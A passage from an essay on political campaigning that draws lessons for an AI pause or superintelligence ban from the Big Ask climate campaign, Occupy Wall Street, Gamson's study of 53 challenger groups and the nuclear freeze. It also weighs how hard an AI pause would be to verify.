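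Members of the public asked their own MP to sign a parliamentary petition for the law. About 200 postcards seemed to be enough to persuade an MP. By November 2006, some 130,000 people had contacted their MP, an average of about 200 for each of the 646 MPs, and 412 MPs had signed.

The signatures did not commit anyone to a vote, but they arrived while the parties were competing over the environment. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted to improve his party's image and backed the bill in September 2006. David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, had been unconvinced by the idea, but he reportedly said in private that Labour "cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". He promised legislation within six weeks of Cameron's announcement.

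Friends of the Earth then asked for a tougher bill. It won a provision on aviation and shipping and a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050, up from 60%. Ministers refused annual targets because one cold winter could cause the government to miss them. They chose five-year carbon budgets instead, which were close to Worthington's original idea. By then she was helping the government draft the bill, and she thought the campaign's insistence on annual targets was a distraction. The Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008.

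Besides the campaign, Carter and Childs credit stronger scientific evidence, the 2005 G8 summit, Al Gore's film, the Stern report on the economic costs of climate change, and pressure from business. Friends of the Earth groups took the same demand to other European countries from 2008 with less immediate success, which suggests how much these conditions mattered. The financial crisis had made climate change a lower priority, and individual members were harder to pressure where people voted for party lists. The groups were also smaller, so the comparison is rough.

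### Occupy Wall Street's refusal

By contrast, the Occupy Wall Street protest, which began in New York's Zuccotti Park on 17 September 2011, never agreed on a demand. Adbusters, the Canadian magazine that called for the protest, had asked on its poster, "What is our one demand?" and suggested a presidential commission on money in politics. Some protesters thought petitioning politicians would mean recognizing the authority of a system the rich had bought. Others feared that a list would divide the anarchists, trade unionists and liberals in the park, or that politicians would grant one small item and declare the matter closed. A working group drafted a demand for a huge public jobs programme, but the protest's general assembly did not adopt it.

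Occupy Wall Street changed the public debate without agreeing on specific demands. "We are the 99%" became a common way to talk about inequality, and Politico found that news mentions of "income inequality" rose about fivefold within weeks. The Pew Research Center reported that 66% of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor in December 2011, up from 47% in 2009, though the weak economy may explain part of that rise.

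No federal law on inequality can be clearly traced to Occupy Wall Street. President Obama proposed a minimum tax on millionaires two days after the occupation began, too soon for the protest to have inspired it, and the Senate blocked the tax in April 2012. Some participants did work on policy details. One group, Occupy the SEC, sent regulators a 325-page comment on a rule restricting banks' trading, but that rule came from a law passed in 2010, the year before the protest.

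New York State may be an exception. A tax surcharge on high incomes was due to expire at the end of 2011, and Governor Andrew Cuomo opposed renewing it. Unions and community groups had been campaigning to keep it, and protesters inspired by Occupy camped near his office. In December the state adopted a new top rate that was slightly lower than the old one and started at a higher income. Cuomo also had a budget gap to fill. If the protests helped, it was because the unions and community groups had already made a specific demand with a deadline. Coxon's defenders think a warning should work the same way.

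### Gamson's 53 groups

Because a few famous cases can support almost any lesson, the sociologist William Gamson sampled 53 groups that challenged those in power in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Fuller reports that 49% of them won most or all of what they sought. Single-issue groups succeeded more often than groups with several issues, according to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994).

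Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and concluded that a group's organization and tactics had no effect. Goldstone argued that success depended on national crises, an idea close to Kingdon's policy window. Gamson disputed this, and several other reanalyses mostly supported Gamson. One of them, by Steedly and Foley, ranked the factors that went with success. Not trying to displace the group's opponents came first. Having specific and limited goals came fourth, behind having allies and avoiding internal splits.

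That finding may matter for AI. AI companies could stay in business under a law requiring safety tests. They could also keep selling existing products under a ban on superintelligence, but the ban would end what some of them describe as their purpose, so those companies might resist it as if it would shut them down.

Gamson's result is weaker evidence for making specific demands than it first appears. He counted how many issues each group had, but a group can have a single issue and still be vague about it, as the freeze campaign was. The sample is also small. Even if the groups were split evenly between one issue and several, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 27 percentage points.

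### When a simple demand helped

These campaigns suggest that a simple demand works best when its target can grant it. Any MP could sign the Big Ask petition, and a government with a majority could pass the bill. The freeze needed the agreement of a president who opposed it and of a Soviet government that American voters could not remove.

It also helped when a demand was tied to a scheduled government decision. Friends of the Earth could press ministers before the Queen's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the coming year. Opponents of the MX missile could focus on the annual budget, and New York's campaigners could focus on a tax that was about to expire. The freeze resolution had no such deadline, so Congress could debate it for months without settling anything.

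The demand also had to keep its meaning when politicians rewrote it. Anyone could see whether ministers had raised the emissions target from 60% to 80%, and MPs could compare the government's bill with the campaign's draft. Cameron's own version kept the annual targets and added an independent committee. "Freeze" had no number, so Reagan could endorse a freeze that began after years of negotiation. Campaigners can check a text for this weakness by asking whether an opponent could vote for it without changing what they do.

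Friends of the Earth probably benefited from having a draft bill before it had a mass campaign. Forsberg's text was never meant as legislation, Cortright writes, and when politicians introduced their own resolutions early, the campaign had little choice but to go along. AI campaigners are better prepared in this respect, since supporters of a ban have published bills in both Washington and London. But the Big Ask had a good target, a deadline, a draft bill and an ambitious opposition leader all at once, so its success cannot show which mattered most.

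### Where AI differs

An AI pause would probably be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman judged that satellites and similar means could detect missile deployments and full test launches fairly easily, but that production was difficult to monitor. Forsberg, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, argued that a complete halt would make checking easier, presumably because any new activity would be suspicious. An AI pause would lack this advantage because data centres would keep running existing models for customers. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records, and the Soviet Union often resisted similar access in the case of weapons.

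A freeze also appeals least to the side that is behind. According to the National Academies, the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 because it would lock in Soviet inferiority, and Reagan objected in 1982 that a freeze would do the same to the United States. China's laboratories are behind America's, so China might object to an AI freeze for the same reason.

The commercial stakes are different too. The freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in 1983, but the government was the only customer and could have spent the money elsewhere. AI companies have private customers and investors, and lgonza and their co-author found that these companies meet British ministers far more often than outside groups do. But businesses sometimes support specific demands, as in 2005, when energy companies joined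 environmental groups in asking for annual emissions targets because they wanted certainty before they invested.

Speed may be the largest difference. The Big Ask took three and a half years to produce an Act, and more than seven and a half years passed between Forsberg's Call and the 1987 treaty. At the same pace, counting from the October 2026 walkout, an AI law would arrive in April 2030 and a treaty in the middle of 2034. Both could be too late if the fears Coxon reported are justified. The effects of delay were also easier to reverse in the 1980s. The 1987 treaty led the two countries to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles they had already built, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once copies of it are public.
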